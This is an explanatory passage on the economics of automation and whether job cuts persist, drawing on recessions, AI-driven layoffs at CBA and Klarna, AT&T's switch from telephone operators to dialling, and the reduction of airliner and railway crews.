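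Now suppose wages fall after the firm has bought the machine. The $200,000 is a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that the firm cannot recover by reversing the decision. The firm bears the $20,000 of interest whatever it does next, so going back to a worker saves only the $50,000 running cost. Finding and training a new worker costs $60,000, or $6,000 a year in interest. The firm therefore goes back only if

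wage + $6,000 < $50,000,

which means a wage below $44,000.

When the wage is between $44,000 and $70,000, the firm's choice depends on whether it has already bought the machine. At $60,000, a firm that never bought the machine keeps its worker, while a firm that bought it when the wage was $75,000 keeps the machine and does not rehire. The cost of the machine accounts for $20,000 of the $26,000 gap between the two thresholds, and the cost of rehiring accounts for the other $6,000.

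The example assumes that the machine lasts forever and has no resale value. If the firm could sell it for $100,000, it would return to human labor at any wage below $54,000. If the machine broke down beyond repair, the firm would have to spend another $200,000 to stay automated, so it would return to human labor at any wage below $64,000. Most of the persistence therefore disappears once the machine needs replacing.

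Uncertainty about wages makes reversal less likely. At a wage of $40,000, switching back to a worker saves the firm $10,000 a year, so it needs six years to recover the $60,000 it spends on the switch, even before interest. A manager who expects wages to rise again within three years will leave the machine running.

The same reasoning applies when employers automate for reasons other than wages. Grensing-Pophal notes that some employers automated during the COVID-19 pandemic because machines could not infect anyone. That advantage shrank as the pandemic eased, but a restaurant that had already paid for its ordering screens had little reason to remove them.

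### Jobs lost in recessions

Recessions offer a rough test of whether job cuts last, because demand falls and then recovers. If employers cut jobs only because they had too few customers, the jobs should return once demand recovers.

In the United States, many routine jobs lost in downturns did not return. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied 35 years of decline in middle-skill occupations that mostly follow set procedures, such as clerical and assembly work. They found that essentially all the job losses in these occupations happened in economic downturns, and that the country had "jobless recoveries", in which output rebounds but employment hardly does, because these jobs did not recover. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, cite figures showing that in the two years after a recession, American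 employment grew by a little over 5 per cent before 1990 and by just under 1 per cent since.

Each recession therefore seems to bring automation cuts that are not later reversed. But the warehouse automated because labour had become expensive, whereas recessions tend to make labour cheaper. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) collect several explanations from earlier work for why firms might still automate in a recession. These include that reorganising costs a firm less when it has few orders to interrupt, and that managers may turn their attention from growth to efficiency.

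On these accounts, the recession may affect only the timing of a firm's job cuts. If software could already do much of the clerks' work in 2007, a firm that dismissed them in 2009 had no reason to rehire them in 2012, even if rehiring cost nothing.

Graetz and Michaels tested whether technology explains the missing jobs by looking at other rich countries, which had access to much the same technology. They examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries. Employment recoveries after 1985 were slower than earlier ones in the United States, but not significantly slower in the other countries as a whole. Industries with more routine work, or more work that robots could do, did not recover more slowly either. Industries with more computing equipment did have slower job growth in the first year of recent recoveries, which gives the technology explanation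 some support, but the difference had gone by the second year.

Graetz and Michaels therefore think the causes may be specific to the United States, such as longer unemployment benefits or weaker unions. Their criticism is mainly about timing, since middle-skill jobs also declined in other rich countries, but perhaps steadily rather than in recessions. A steady decline cannot show that job cuts persist, because conditions never change back to give the jobs a chance to return.

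Hershbein and Kahn have better evidence on persistence, because they compared places within one country that could buy the same computers but suffered different shocks. They analyzed nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They used each metropolitan area's earlier mix of industries to predict how badly the 2007–09 recession would hit it, then compared an area at the 90th percentile of predicted severity with one at the 10th.

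Detroit and Pittsburgh were roughly at those two points. In 2007, about a third of job advertisements in each city listed an education requirement. By 2010 the share had risen in both cities, but it had risen nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit. Detroit's requirements were still higher in 2015, although unemployment in both cities had returned to its pre-recession level.

Across all areas, the average difference was smaller. The share of advertisements with an education requirement rose by 5.4 percentage points more in a hard-hit area by 2010, and 76 per cent of that gap remained in 2015. For experience requirements, the gap was 5.0 points, and 85 per cent of it remained. Hard-hit areas also adopted more personal computers, and firms that invested more in equipment were more likely to raise their requirements. Firms that had raised their requirements early accounted for much of the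 later difference.

A temporary shock therefore left a lasting difference between places with access to the same technology. In clerical, administrative and sales work, employers in hard-hit areas continued to look for better-qualified people. These areas did not lose more of these jobs than other areas, and pay for them rose slightly in comparison. In production work, employment stayed lower in hard-hit areas and the requirements hardly changed. The recession seems to have permanently eliminated factory jobs, while turning some office jobs into jobs for better-qualified people.

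Even the factory evidence has a weakness, because conditions in hard-hit areas had not fully recovered by 2015. The employment rate of people without any college education was still about one percentage point lower there.

In *Downskilling* (2016), Modestino, Shoag and Ballance dispute how long the higher requirements lasted. Using 82.5 million online job advertisements, they found that requirements fell as the labour market improved between 2010 and 2014. For each percentage point that local unemployment fell, the share of jobs requiring a bachelor's degree fell by about 0.27 points, and the share requiring at least five years' experience fell by about 0.23 points.

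They also studied counties near fracking booms, where gas drilling left fewer workers available to firms in unrelated industries. Those firms lowered their requirements too. Drilling technology could hardly have changed how they worked, so employers seem to ask for more when they have more applicants.

Hershbein and Kahn reply that the disagreement depends heavily on a brief dip in requirements in 2012. Their results also hold when they control for the local supply of skilled workers. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since Hershbein and Kahn's figures imply that about a quarter of the extra education requirements had disappeared by 2015. Some of the increase was probably opportunistic, but most seems to have lasted at least five years.

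### Who is left to rehire?

The $60,000 cost of rehiring applies only if the firm can find a suitable worker. That is less likely if employers have automated the junior work that used to give people experience. If software enters the accounts office's bills for 20 years and the firm then wants more people who can settle disputes, it may find few who have learned how.

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model how this shortage could develop. Workers in their model live for two periods. They can choose a career in which they do junior work first and senior work later, or a job in which experience makes no difference. Machines can replace the junior workers but not the senior ones. If α is the weight of senior work in production and w_J is the junior wage, then in the long run the senior wage is

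w_S = α × ((1 − α)/w_J)^((1−α)/α).

When machines push the junior wage down, the senior wage goes up. If α = 2/3, juniors earn $40,000 a year and seniors earn $80,000, then machines that become 10 per cent cheaper than juniors lower junior pay to $36,000 and raise senior pay to about $84,300. The total is almost unchanged, but more of it comes later in the career. If a young person values a dollar earned in the second half of a career at 50 cents today, the combined value of one junior year and one senior year falls from $80,000 to about $78,200. Some people then choose other work, so fewer experienced workers are available when the current ones retire.

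When machines are only slightly cheaper than juniors, total output in the model rises at first, because the older generation still has its experience, but falls below its original level once that generation has gone. If the machines are much cheaper, the savings outweigh the loss of experience and output ends up higher.

Asriyan and colleagues do not model employers trying to reverse the cuts, but their assumptions imply that reversal would be slow. Employers could hire juniors again at once, but would have to wait for them to become seniors, which takes 20 years in the version of the model fitted to the American economy. In another version, people can go straight into senior jobs, but they are less productive than those who have done the junior work.

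An employer that cuts its junior posts may not notice the problem, because it can hire experienced people from its competitors. This stops working once the competitors have cut their junior posts too. The cuts can therefore look reversible to every firm in an industry even though the industry as a whole could not reverse them quickly.

Automating junior work can also make it profitable to automate senior work, because it raises senior wages. Suppose a system that does the senior work costs $82,000 a year. An employer would not buy it when seniors earn $80,000, but would when they earn $84,300. But the market wage rises for every employer, including one that has automated nothing. This would produce a ratchet across the whole occupation without making early adopters any more likely than other employers to automate senior work.

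Asriyan and colleagues tested the model on robots in American industries, using census and survey data from 1970 to 2020. They estimated that robots could do 21 per cent of the tasks in junior occupations and 6 per cent in senior ones. For each industry, they measured how strongly exposure to robots was concentrated among younger workers in 1980. For the same overall exposure to robots, an industry where this concentration was one standard deviation stronger later had about 10 per cent lower employment than it would otherwise have had. Its workforce also became older, and pay rose faster over a worker's career.

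These results fit the model, but other differences between the industries, such as competition from imports, could explain part of them. They show that industries shrank and their workforces aged, but not that any employer tried to rebuild its staff and failed. There are only a few years of data on whether AI is having the same effect on young workers.

### Employers that reversed AI cuts

The clearest reversal so far is at Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA). In July 2025 the bank told its staff's union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot, which answers and sorts customer calls. The bank claimed the bot was reducing the number of calls staff had to take. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* gives the workers' account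 that calls were increasing, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering the phones.

The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had grown and that it still needed the 45 roles, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologised to staff. Workers could keep their jobs, seek another role at the bank or leave voluntarily, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

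The bank reversed its decision on the 45 roles linked to the bot, half of the 90. It offered all 45 workers the chance to stay, but not all of them necessarily accepted. The bank cancelled a cut rather than rehiring people it had already let go. It did so within weeks, while it could still offer people their existing jobs, and so avoided most of the cost of finding and training replacements.

CBA misjudged how much work the software would remove. The bank admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", in a statement quoted in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025). It might have discovered the mistake by itself as the queues grew, but the union and the tribunal pressed it to check before the workers had gone. Employers without such pressure may find out later, when reversal is more expensive.

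The Swedish payments company Klarna is a much weaker example of reversal, although reports on rehiring often mention it. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had reduced its staff by about 40 per cent, which he attributed partly to investment in AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna and Ford among companies that are rehiring workers after AI systems fell short.

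But Klarna reported that by the end of 2025 its headcount was 49 per cent lower than in late 2022, while revenue had risen by 104 per cent. It is unclear how many people Klarna has rehired, or on what terms, but any who returned before 2026 were too few to stop the total from falling.

These figures would not show rehiring in 2026, and a company's headcount usually leaves out people who work for its contractors. Klarna could therefore have restored some human customer service without adding employees. That would reverse the cut for customers who want to speak to a person, but it would not restore the old jobs.

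Other reports suggest that reversals are common. Puri (2026) reports in *AI Layoffs Backfire* that many companies are reversing AI cuts because the technology could not replace judgement and empathy. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) attributes rehiring to expected savings that never arrived. But we can't tell from "many companies" what share of the cut jobs were restored.

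Surveys of employers who regret their AI cuts can also overstate reversals. If a firm cuts 100 posts and later brings back ten people as contractors, a survey could count it as having reversed its AI layoffs, although 90 posts are gone and the other ten are less secure. Vendors and consultancies that run these surveys may also sell workforce planning or advice on adopting AI, so they benefit if employers worry about getting it wrong. A more useful survey would ask how many posts each employer cut, how many it refilled, and whether the pay and contracts were the same.

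The Federal Reserve Bank of New York does not have this commercial interest, though its survey was not designed to measure reversals. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* reported the results in September 2026. Among service firms that used AI, 4 per cent had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, while 15 per cent were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would have. About 13 per cent said that AI had led them to hire more, often to help them use it.

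The last group should not count as reversals, because a firm that dismisses ten call handlers and hires ten software specialists has not restored the old posts. The 15 per cent that left vacancies empty matter more for judging whether cuts last, because they have no dismissed workers to call back and no announcement to withdraw. For these firms, a reversal would mostly mean filling the same vacancies again, which a count of rehired workers would miss.

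### Is rented AI easier to reverse?

An employer that pays for AI by the month can stop paying, whereas the warehouse cannot get its $200,000 back. The table compares the warehouse machine with four ways of renting software. In each case the firm automates when the worker costs more than $70,000 a year, so the arrangements differ only in how easily the firm can reverse that decision.

| Arrangement | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Cost of rehiring | Firm goes back if the wage is below |
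|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $200,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| Rented software | none | $70,000 | $60,000 | $64,000 |
| Rented software that needs setting up | $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Rented software, experienced workers scarce | none | $70,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Rented software, worker still on the staff | none | $70,000 | none | $70,000 |

Renting removes most of the gap if the software works as soon as the firm subscribes. It removes less if the firm first has to connect the software to its records, rewrite its procedures and train the remaining staff, because the money spent on that work is sunk, like the price of a machine. The fourth row shows that even software with no set-up cost can be hard to abandon if the firm can no longer find experienced people. The last row is closest to the case of CBA, which could reverse its decision before the workers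 had left.

Renting also makes automation cheaper to try. A firm that would never risk $200,000 on an untested machine may replace a worker with software after seeing a demonstration. Employers will make more cuts on weak evidence, so we should expect more reversals with AI than with machinery, even if the technology is just as good.

The supplier can also take advantage of a customer that has dismissed its staff by raising the price. For example, a firm might replace a worker who costs $72,000 a year with software rented at $70,000. Once the worker has gone, the supplier can charge almost $78,000 before rehiring becomes cheaper, or almost $92,000 if experienced workers are scarce. Competition between suppliers would limit this, as long as switching is easy.

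A reversal may not last, either. Suppose the firm in the third row goes back to using a worker but keeps the connections and procedures it paid $100,000 to set up. If these still work with a later version of the software, the firm can automate again for only the $60,000 yearly cost. It will do so when a worker costs more than $60,000 a year, while a firm that never tried the software will wait until a worker costs more than $70,000. This is dependence without persistence, because the post came back but the first attempt made a second cut more likely.

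## Why did telephone operators take decades to disappear?

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, left an unusually long record of one employer automating one job. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators who connected calls by hand. Almon Strowger invented a machine for connecting calls in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses the company's archives to explain why the change took almost 90 years.

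### Which calls did machines take first?

Customers' telephone lines met at a local office called an exchange. When a customer wanted to make a call, a light came on in front of an "A" operator, who asked for the number. If her switchboard reached the other line, she could connect the two with a wire. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other customer and completed the connection. The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers or helped callers who had dialled or asked for the wrong one.

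Dialling replaced the A and B operators on local calls. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines were connected. Operators still handled long-distance calls, directory enquiries, emergencies and callers who ran into trouble. In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected the machines to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

The table shows the spread of dialling in AT&T's network alongside the census counts of operators from *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024).

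| Year | Share of AT&T telephones on dial | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | almost none | 73,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | just starting | 135,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 41,200 |

The number of operators kept rising through the first decade of automation because Americans made many more calls. Between 1917 and 1927, calls rose by 45 per cent and the number of women working for telephone companies, most of them operators, rose by 42 per cent. Telephone companies typically raised their rates when a city changed to dialling, citing the cost of the equipment, so lower prices do not explain the extra calls, although they would in the headcount formula.

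In the 1930s the share of telephones on dial nearly doubled, but telephone companies lost only 16 per cent of their operators. Hotels, hospitals and large firms hired more operators for their own switchboards, so the total number of operators fell by only about 5 per cent.

The job losses fell on the young, white, American-born women whom AT&T mainly recruited. The number of them working as operators at telephone companies fell from about 108,000 to 42,000 over the decade, while the number of other operators there rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. The remaining work was more complex and required experience, which fits Autor and Thompson's account of what happens when automation removes the easier tasks.

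Neither study counts operators after 1940, but some of their work continued after the manual exchanges were gone. In Autor and Thompson's data, telephone operators were among the occupations whose employment collapsed between 1980 and 2018, so many were still working in 1980, two years after Santa Catalina changed over.

### Why did AT&T wait 30 years to start?

At first, the machines were not good enough to replace operators. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic systems saved little money and performed no better than its operators, who were already fast and accurate. The company tested automatic systems almost continuously from 1907, and needed about another decade to match the operators' speed and error rate.

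The company had also built the rest of its business around operators. Without them, it needed another way to monitor calls and help callers who got stuck. Customers' telephones had no dials. Automatic exchanges had to pass calls to and from manual ones, which required switchboards that could work with both.

Even the telephone numbers were unsuitable for dialing. In a large city, a customer asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial with ten digits could not send a name. AT&T put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

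Customers then had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations, and some customers resented doing the operator's work. Regulators had to approve new prices. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, although technicians could cut the old wires and connect the new ones in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

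When dialling arrived, telephone companies gave the operator's remaining tasks to other workers, and they employed more clerks and mechanics in the cities that changed over. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore reject the explanation that operators were hard to replace because the same woman connected calls, timed them and wrote the tickets. In Garicano and colleagues' terms, the operator's job was a weak bundle. Her tasks were easier to separate from one another than call switching was to separate from the rest of the company.

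### Why did large cities go first?

A network with N customers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 customers. As a city grew, its operators had to learn more exchange names and switchboard positions, and calls had to pass through more operators.

Feigenbaum and Gross model the cost of manual service as proportional to the number of possible connections. If each costs c by hand and c′ by machine, the saving from automation is roughly

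(c − c′) × N²/2,

so a city with ten times as many customers saves a hundred times as much. This probably exaggerates the advantage of size. The number of American telephones more than tripled between 1907 and 1937, but the number of calls per telephone fell slightly, so most of the new possible connections can't have produced much work. Still, the saving only has to grow faster than the cost of the equipment for large cities to go first.

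Larger cities were more likely to have dialling by 1940. Of the 50 largest cities in the study, 98 per cent had at least some, compared with 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest.

AT&T also worried about a shortage of operators, much of it created by the company's own growth. In a 1930 memo, it warned that if it kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But cities where more young women had jobs did not get dialling sooner, so a general shortage of workers does not explain which cities got it first.

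Small independent telephone companies had adopted Strowger's machines decades earlier, often in rural exchanges where round-the-clock service was hard to provide. A small exchange needs an operator on duty overnight however few calls come in, so a machine that handles local calls can save a whole post. Some of the smallest exchanges therefore had a reason to automate early, even though AT&T left its own small exchanges until last.

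### What happened to the operators?

To measure the effect on workers, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of when each city switched to dialling, and combined these with an AT&T list of large cities. Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where dialling usually reached all customers at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census.

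They compared changes in employment in cities that got dialling with changes over the same years in cities that did not, allowing for different trends in large and small places. The comparison is most reliable when the date of the switch was partly a matter of chance. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing city ten miles away, did so in March 1939. Before the switch, employment among young women followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

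Feigenbaum and Gross report that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a city changed over. The fall among operators of all ages was smaller. In their study of AT&T, they put it at nearly 50 per cent, but that estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 36 per cent. Both figures are well below the 70 to 80 per cent that the engineers had expected in large cities.

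Some of this reduction required no dismissals. Operator turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, so an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff could have lost a third of its operators within a year. The exchange still needed a fully staffed switchboard until its last night of manual service, so telephone companies hired temporary operators to fill the gap.

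Many women did lose their jobs, however. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next using family trees compiled by users of the genealogy website FamilySearch, because many of the women had changed their surnames on marriage. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

In cities that kept manual service, roughly a quarter of operators were still operators ten years later. In cities that switched to dial, the share was about 8 percentage points lower. Older women lost most, with those over 25 about 7 points less likely to have any job than women of the same age in cities that kept manual service. Among women of all ages who were still working, those from cities that switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Few found other work at a telephone company or on a private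 switchboard.

Young women who entered the labour market later did better. The share with jobs hardly changed after dialling arrived, although the estimate is too imprecise to confidently rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Among those who worked, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. Women in their early twenties more often went into office work at similar pay, while teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

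Much of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. This looks like the reinstatement effect, and Feigenbaum and Gross found little support for other explanations. Dialling saved businesses less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, too little to raise demand for workers noticeably. They found no clear fall in wages, but could not exclude a change of 10 per cent in either direction. The recovery also depended on the local economy, as young women's employment did fall after the change in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

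### Did one exchange lead to the next?

AT&T's records give some support to dependence. The company learned from each installation and eventually had a routine it could repeat from town to town. Some of the work, such as putting letters on the dial and learning to make switches in large numbers at its manufacturing arm, had to be done only once and helped with every later exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think learning by doing probably mattered more than the company's other ways of learning, but they give no figures for the cost of successive installations, so we can't tell how much cheaper the later ones were.

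AT&T could also learn about automatic switching without automating its own exchanges. In 1904 its engineers studied Strowger exchanges that independent companies were running in Chicago, Dayton and other cities. A company that had stayed fully manual could have done the same in 1930, with far more exchanges to study.

Feigenbaum and Gross's model includes a stronger kind of dependence, between call switching and the company's other activities. Automating either saves α/2 on each activity, and the company saves a further β when both use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. Suppose α/2 is 10 cents and β is 15 cents. Automating only the billing in a manual exchange saves 10 cents but loses the 15-cent benefit of matching, so costs rise by 5 cents. In an exchange that already has automatic switching, the same change saves 25 cents. But in this model, a company whose operations were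 all manual would not automate switching alone, since that would also lose the benefit of matching. It would wait until automating everything was worth the cost, then do it all at once. The model therefore explains a long delay better than a series of job cuts.

AT&T's regional companies decided for themselves when to convert each exchange, which makes a direct test possible. If each conversion depended strongly on earlier ones, a company that had already converted several cities should have converted the next one sooner than a less experienced company with a city of the same size in the same year. Neither study includes this comparison. The long gap between the conversions of Lawrence and Lowell suggests that one success did not create much pressure to convert similar cities nearby. Countries that started early could also take decades to finish. Britain and Australia both opened their first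 automatic exchanges in 1912, seven years before AT&T's first, but Britain kept some manual exchanges until 1976 and Australia until 1991.

Persistence is easier to see, because demand for telephone calls fell during the Depression and then recovered. Calls rose by 12 per cent between 1932 and 1937, to more than in 1927, yet the number of women at telephone companies fell from about 205,000 to 203,000. Dialling had spread in the meantime, so the same number of calls needed fewer operators. AT&T planned few new conversions to dial during the slump, but the share of telephones on dial still rose over the decade, so it can't have returned many exchanges to manual service. Sunk costs may have kept it from doing so, but it might have preferred dial equipment even without them.

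Larger markets and better machines explain most of the order in which the jobs disappeared. Cities that first got dialling between 1921 and 1925 had averaged 117,000 adults in 1910, compared with 9,000 for those that got it between 1936 and 1940. We would expect this pattern if better equipment and growing networks made automation worthwhile in smaller and smaller places. Dependence probably helped AT&T once it had solved the problems that all its exchanges shared, but we don't need it to explain why Santa Catalina, with about 2,000 residents, was automated last.

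## How did airliner and train crews shrink?

Airliner cockpits and locomotive cabs have a fixed set of posts, so employers have to cut whole posts to shrink a crew, whereas a telephone company could cut some of an exchange's operators and keep the rest. In the 1940s, a cockpit crew of five might work a long ocean flight, with two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, but today only the pilots are left.

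| Post | Main duties | What took over | When airlines dropped the post | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse code | Long-distance voice radio | Mostly the 1940s and 1950s | Pilots speak to controllers |
| Navigator | Finding the aircraft's position over oceans | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own movements | Mostly the 1960s and 1970s | Pilots enter and check the route |
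| Flight engineer | Managing engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Automatic controls, then computer displays and warnings | From the 1960s on small jets and the 1980s on large ones | Pilots in flight, mechanics on the ground |

Cockpit crews grew before they shrank. Until 1931, American rules required only one pilot, and airlines resisted paying for anyone else. FAA's *World* (1981), the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration, quotes an airline executive who called a crew of four an "economic absurdity" when flights averaged about seven passengers.

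The first two cuts seem to have come from separate improvements in technology. Voice radio couldn't do the navigator's job of finding an aircraft's position over the Atlantic, and inertial navigation would have been just as useful to an airline that still employed radio operators. The flight engineer's history is better evidence of how employers cut posts, because some airlines kept a third person for more than a decade in cockpits designed for two.

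### Why did airliners have flight engineers?

The first flight engineers were mechanics whom Pan American put on its aircraft in 1933 to make repairs at remote airfields. In 1940 the airline TWA used flight engineers to relieve the pilots of work on its new four-engine Stratoliner, although the aircraft was approved to fly with a crew of two.

After the Second World War, pilots argued that four-engine aircraft had become too complicated for two people. The twin-engine DC-3 had 188 items needing the crew's attention, and the four-engine DC-6 had 445. A series of crashes in 1947 increased political support for their case. In 1948, the regulator required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds.

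The FAA magazine calls this an odd rule. An aircraft's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to fly, and the rule exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, which had been in most of the accidents. American Airlines objected that an engineer on its DC-6s would have nothing to do, because they had no engineer's controls. The regulator replied that the engineer could keep a lookout from the spare seat. The DC-6 therefore kept the post, even though the engineer could not do the work that had justified the rule.

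Jets made the dispute worse. A Boeing 707 could do the work of three propeller-driven DC-7s with no more pilots than one DC-7, so pilots feared for their jobs. Their main union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), demanded that a pilot take the third seat, while the flight engineers' union wanted to keep it for mechanics. American Airlines avoided a strike by employing both, which put a fourth person with no meaningful duties in the cockpit. Airlines took nearly six years to get rid of the extra post.

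In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began setting the minimum crew for each aircraft type by workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

### Three people in a two-person cockpit

United Airlines nevertheless flew the 737 with a crew of three until 1981. The FAA had certified the aircraft for two, as the chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) shows, and the third post came from labour agreements and arbitration. Freeze's *Aviation's Safeguard*, published by the pilots' union ALPA, instead says that Boeing required a three-person crew on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy.

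United and the union tested crews of two and three. Arbitrators concluded that two people should eventually be enough but that a third would improve safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 an arbitration panel kept the third person through United's next union contract, and three other airlines followed.

After that, the size of a 737's cockpit crew depended on the airline. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two people, citing Hawaii's good weather and light traffic. In 1973 another arbitrator kept three at Wien, an Alaskan airline. Frontier's pilots accepted two in a 1976 contract. Wien's pilots went on strike over the third crew member in 1977 and accepted two in 1979. By 1980 only United and Western still used three.

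These airlines could all buy the same aircraft, so better technology can't explain why Aloha cut the post ten years before United. United's third crew member sat in a folding seat that an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so that person could not have any essential duties. United was paying a full salary for someone to help keep watch and possibly replace a pilot who fell ill.

### What did the 1981 Task Force find?

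The argument came to a head over the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for a crew of two in August 1980. ALPA objected and threatened a national stoppage. In March 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a three-man task force, led by the former FAA head John McLucas. It had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

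The unions argued that a third person helped the pilots when they were busy, watched for other aircraft and could step in if a pilot became incapacitated. They also said that automatic systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and sometimes added work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others. They wanted to reduce distractions directly, for instance by stopping unnecessary calls to the cockpit.

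McLucas and colleagues held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and reviewed earlier studies. Boeing claimed in its study that two-person crews were safer, while ALPA favoured three-person crews in its analysis. The Task Force found problems with both, so it compiled its own records of 230 accidents involving American passenger jets. Investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

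| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better in the first three rows and worse in the last. The two measures differ because aircraft with three-person crews made longer flights, averaging about 1.8 hours, judging by the rates, compared with 0.9 for two-person crews. The Task Force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which a different crew size would have done little to prevent.

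Other records partly supported the unions. Two-person crews filed more reports of straying from their assigned altitude. Three-person crews reported near-collisions, and in 37 per cent of those they noticed in time to react, the third person saw the other aircraft first. But these reports were voluntary, and we can't tell how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later. None of the official investigations of the 74 crew-related accidents considered crew size as a cause.

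The Task Force unanimously approved two-person crews for the DC-9-80 and said that two people might also be able to fly the new jets safely. It called the safety records of two- and three-person crews "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two people were at least as safe as three.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the accident figures support. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40 per cent above it. The figures still make it unlikely that the third person prevented a large share of accidents.

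### How did the decision change the Boeing 767?

Boeing had planned to build its first 767s for three-person crews. ALPA's leaders had promised to accept the Task Force's verdict, and in August 1981 United's pilots approved a contract that allowed two-person crews on the 737 and let United fly the 767 with whatever crew the FAA approved. Boeing converted the aircraft it had already built with a flight engineer's station, and the 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982.

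Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that Eastern Air Lines had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on the 757, but the aircraft entered service with two. The Australian airline Ansett took its first 767s with a flight engineer's seat because of its own union agreement.

United's pilots gave way partly because of the Task Force and partly because of price competition. After the government deregulated air fares in 1978, United competed on price with airlines that used smaller crews. A third person in the cockpit could cost an airline $200,000 a year per aircraft, because each aircraft needed several crews to keep it flying. T. P. Austin, an official of United's pilots' union, said the extra pilot "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position".

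In 1965, ten airlines operated 39 jets with two-person crews, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989). By the end of 1983, 227 airlines operated 2,457 of them. Flight engineers kept working on older aircraft for decades because the engineers' controls were on a panel behind the pilots. Airlines cut those jobs as they retired the aircraft.

### Firemen and rear crews on the railways

American railways also kept firemen after replacing the steam locomotives that needed them. Firemen had tended the boilers, but diesel locomotives had no boiler fire to tend, and by 1960 they had replaced nearly all the steam locomotives. A 1937 agreement between the railways and the firemen's union nevertheless required a fireman on diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds. Like the aviation rule, it based crew size on weight. The union argued that the fireman kept a lookout and could take over if the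 driver fell ill, much as ALPA later argued for the third person on the 737.

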